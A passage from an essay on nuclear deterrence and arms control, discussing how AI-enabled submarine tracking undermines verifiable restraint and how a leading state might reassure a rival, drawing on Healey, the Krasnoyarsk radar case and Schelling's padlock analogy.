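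Governments have often wanted to be able to destroy enemy nuclear weapons, to limit the damage if war came anyway. The United States also has allies who may doubt that an American president would risk American cities for theirs. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, observed that deterring the Russians took only 5 percent credibility, while reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. An ability to destroy enemy weapons makes the American promise to defend allies easier to believe. The United States pursued both aims during the Cold War, and its navy threatened Soviet missile submarines even while the country accepted limits on missile defence.

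A leading state that chose restraint could easily demonstrate some of it. Satellites can detect large radars, and a rival would notice thousands of interceptors in orbit. In 1983 American satellites detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later.

Photographs cannot show that a state lacks a sonar algorithm, and even if the state let inspectors examine its software, it could keep another version elsewhere. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI is especially hard to limit because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspections would expose economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable.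 Such standards might help with weapons that many people can observe, but a navy would have no reason to display its submarine-tracking system.

Schelling addressed the problem of proof by making promises less necessary. He compared rivals to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can do business only when both have one. A leading state could similarly help its rival detect attacks reliably. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to share early-warning data and later planned a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

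A rival far behind in AI would have good reason to distrust any equipment or software the leader gave it. It would have more trust in protections it built itself, such as buried cables, covered roads and additional submarines. The leader could let the rival build these, not try to defeat them, and forgo a large missile defence. The rival would still not know how many of its weapons the leader could find, but it could see that the leader had little defence against those that survived.
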